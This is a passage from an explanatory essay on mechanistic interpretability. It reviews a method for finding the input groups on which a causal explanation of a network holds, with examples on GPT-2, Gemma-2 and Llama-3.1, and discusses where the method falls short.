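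*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, gives a case where the available inputs don't allow such a test. Two inputs are always equal, and the output depends only on the first. An explanation that attributes the output to the second still counts as a valid causal abstraction, but it fails when the two inputs differ. A commenter suggested restricting the explanation to cases where the inputs are equal. The post's author replied that the predictions would then be correct, but the explanation still wouldn't be a good account of the mechanism.

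Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to find the conditions under which an explanation works:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Choose a candidate site for the variable, using DAS or another method.
3. Swap the site's activations between every two inputs, in both directions, and link the two inputs if both results agree with the causal model.
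4. Search for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs.

The first test used a version of GPT-2 trained to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true half the time. One site had an IIA of about 78% for the final answer. The method split the inputs by whether "o₁ and o₂" is true. When it is false, the answer is o₃, so a site that holds only o₃ can look like one that holds the answer. If the three values are independent, a perfect copy of o₃ would have an IIA of 81%, so the reported score is about what we would expect from a site that holds only o₃.

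Li and colleagues then made "o₁ and o₂" a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated o₁ from o₂. They conclude that the network uses "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" rather than the equivalent "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)". The two formulas always give the same answer, so only their intermediate variables can distinguish them. Finding a nearly perfect site for "o₁ and o₂" is good evidence for the first formula. A failed search for "o₁ or o₃" would strengthen that evidence.

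The method also worked on a question-answering task with Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt describes ten people doing something, such as filling a cup with beer, and then asks about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. This held for only 24% of input pairs overall. The largest group consisted mainly of questions about the first three people and the last one. A classifier that used only the position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used SAE latents reached 98%. The hypothesis therefore describes the model well at the ends of the list and badly in the middle, a difference that the overall figure doesn't show.

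A third result is less convincing. In Llama-3.1-8B, a learned subspace for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3%. The method found two groups of cities, one mostly English-speaking and one mostly Spanish-speaking, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a handle that does nothing would also score perfectly on those pairs. The high scores within groups therefore don't show that the subspace represents the language. A separate score for pairs where the swap changes the variable, which Chang and colleagues report for equality, would test whether it does.

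The procedure requires a lot of computation, since linking 1,000 inputs takes almost a million swaps. Li and colleagues tested it mainly on hypotheses with a single variable. It also can't find a condition that never varies in the sample. In the three-bit example, suppose a researcher mistakes p for the unit that holds V. If b is 1 on most inputs but not all, the inputs where b is 1 form the largest group, which suggests that b is the missing part of the explanation. If b is always 1, all the inputs form one perfect group, and nothing in the results shows that p is the wrong unit.
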